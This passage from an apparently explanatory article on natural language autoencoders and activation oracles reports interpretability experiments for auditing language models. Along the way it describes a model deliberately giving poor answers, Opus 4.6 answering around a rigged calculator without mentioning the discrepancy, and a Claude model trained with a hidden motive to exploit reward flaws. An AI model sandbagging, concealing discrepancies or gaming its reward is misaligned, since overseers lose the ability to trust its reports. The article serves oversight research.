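None of these experiments used an NLA. An NLA's verbalizer normally receives one activation and no question, so it has fewer cues, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could still infer things the activation doesn't contain. Better evidence comes from cases where the text can't supply the answer. In the Taboo test, researchers fine-tune a model to keep a secret word, then describe its activation just before it starts to reply. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez,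 Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to an NLA. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the models. The original model is a clean control for this sensitivity test, because the difference comes from the fine-tuning.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age group or native language, or a book's historical period. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its activations than with the text. This suggests that the descriptions contain something Qwen doesn't use when it answers directly. Qwen may also have done better because it received several descriptions from each of several positions. The NLA's warm start, which used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, may also have contributed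 by training the verbalizer to describe cues that Qwen misses. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

Descriptions seem less useful for explaining why a model behaved as it did. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions in which a mark always indicated the right answer, then put the mark beside a wrong one. They tested whether descriptions could be used to tell if the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Scores on this task stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

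### Asking a question changes the answer

LIT belongs to a family of tools now known as *activation oracles*, which answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. For example, a researcher can ask directly whether the model represents that it is being tested. But the question is part of the encoder's input, so the answer should also stay the same when the question is reworded.

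Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles from their NLAs and found that rewording the question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test where a model deliberately gave poor answers, they asked in one version why the assistant had answered as it did, and in another whether it had answered out of ethical concern. The second question suggests an answer, so some of the change in scores may be legitimate. The wording still matters to an auditor, because the oracle could agree with a leading question even if the activation contains no information that supports the suggested answer.

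When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, NLA descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply, although nobody had asked about language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted claims like this. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

### Fewer false claims, less sensitivity

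To improve the NLA's descriptions, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims during the last 50 training steps, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The share of correct claims rose substantially, and most other scores held steady. However, the NLA became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the activation.

Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For a text about a Korean language programme's award event, the ordinary NLA named the wrong universities. The NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, which was true but would also be true of many other texts. The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements because a description that fitted every text would never be wrong, yet would have collapsed completely.

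With longer training on reconstruction, descriptions also became less informative about a book's historical period and about the methods a model used on math problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. The standard NLA reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but it mentioned concepts injected at layer 12 more reliably when given an activation from layer 12 or 18. The NLA may therefore omit a concept only because it read the wrong layer.

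### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose NLAs mainly as a way to form hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence the output, supported this account.

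Errors do less harm in this kind of work, because a false lead wastes some time but doesn't become a conclusion. In one experiment, automated auditors had to find the hidden motive of a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. The NLA started from a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the flaws. The NLA also helped auditors who could search all of the model's training data. It gave no advantage to those who could search only the pretraining data, because they quickly found the documents that described the flaws.
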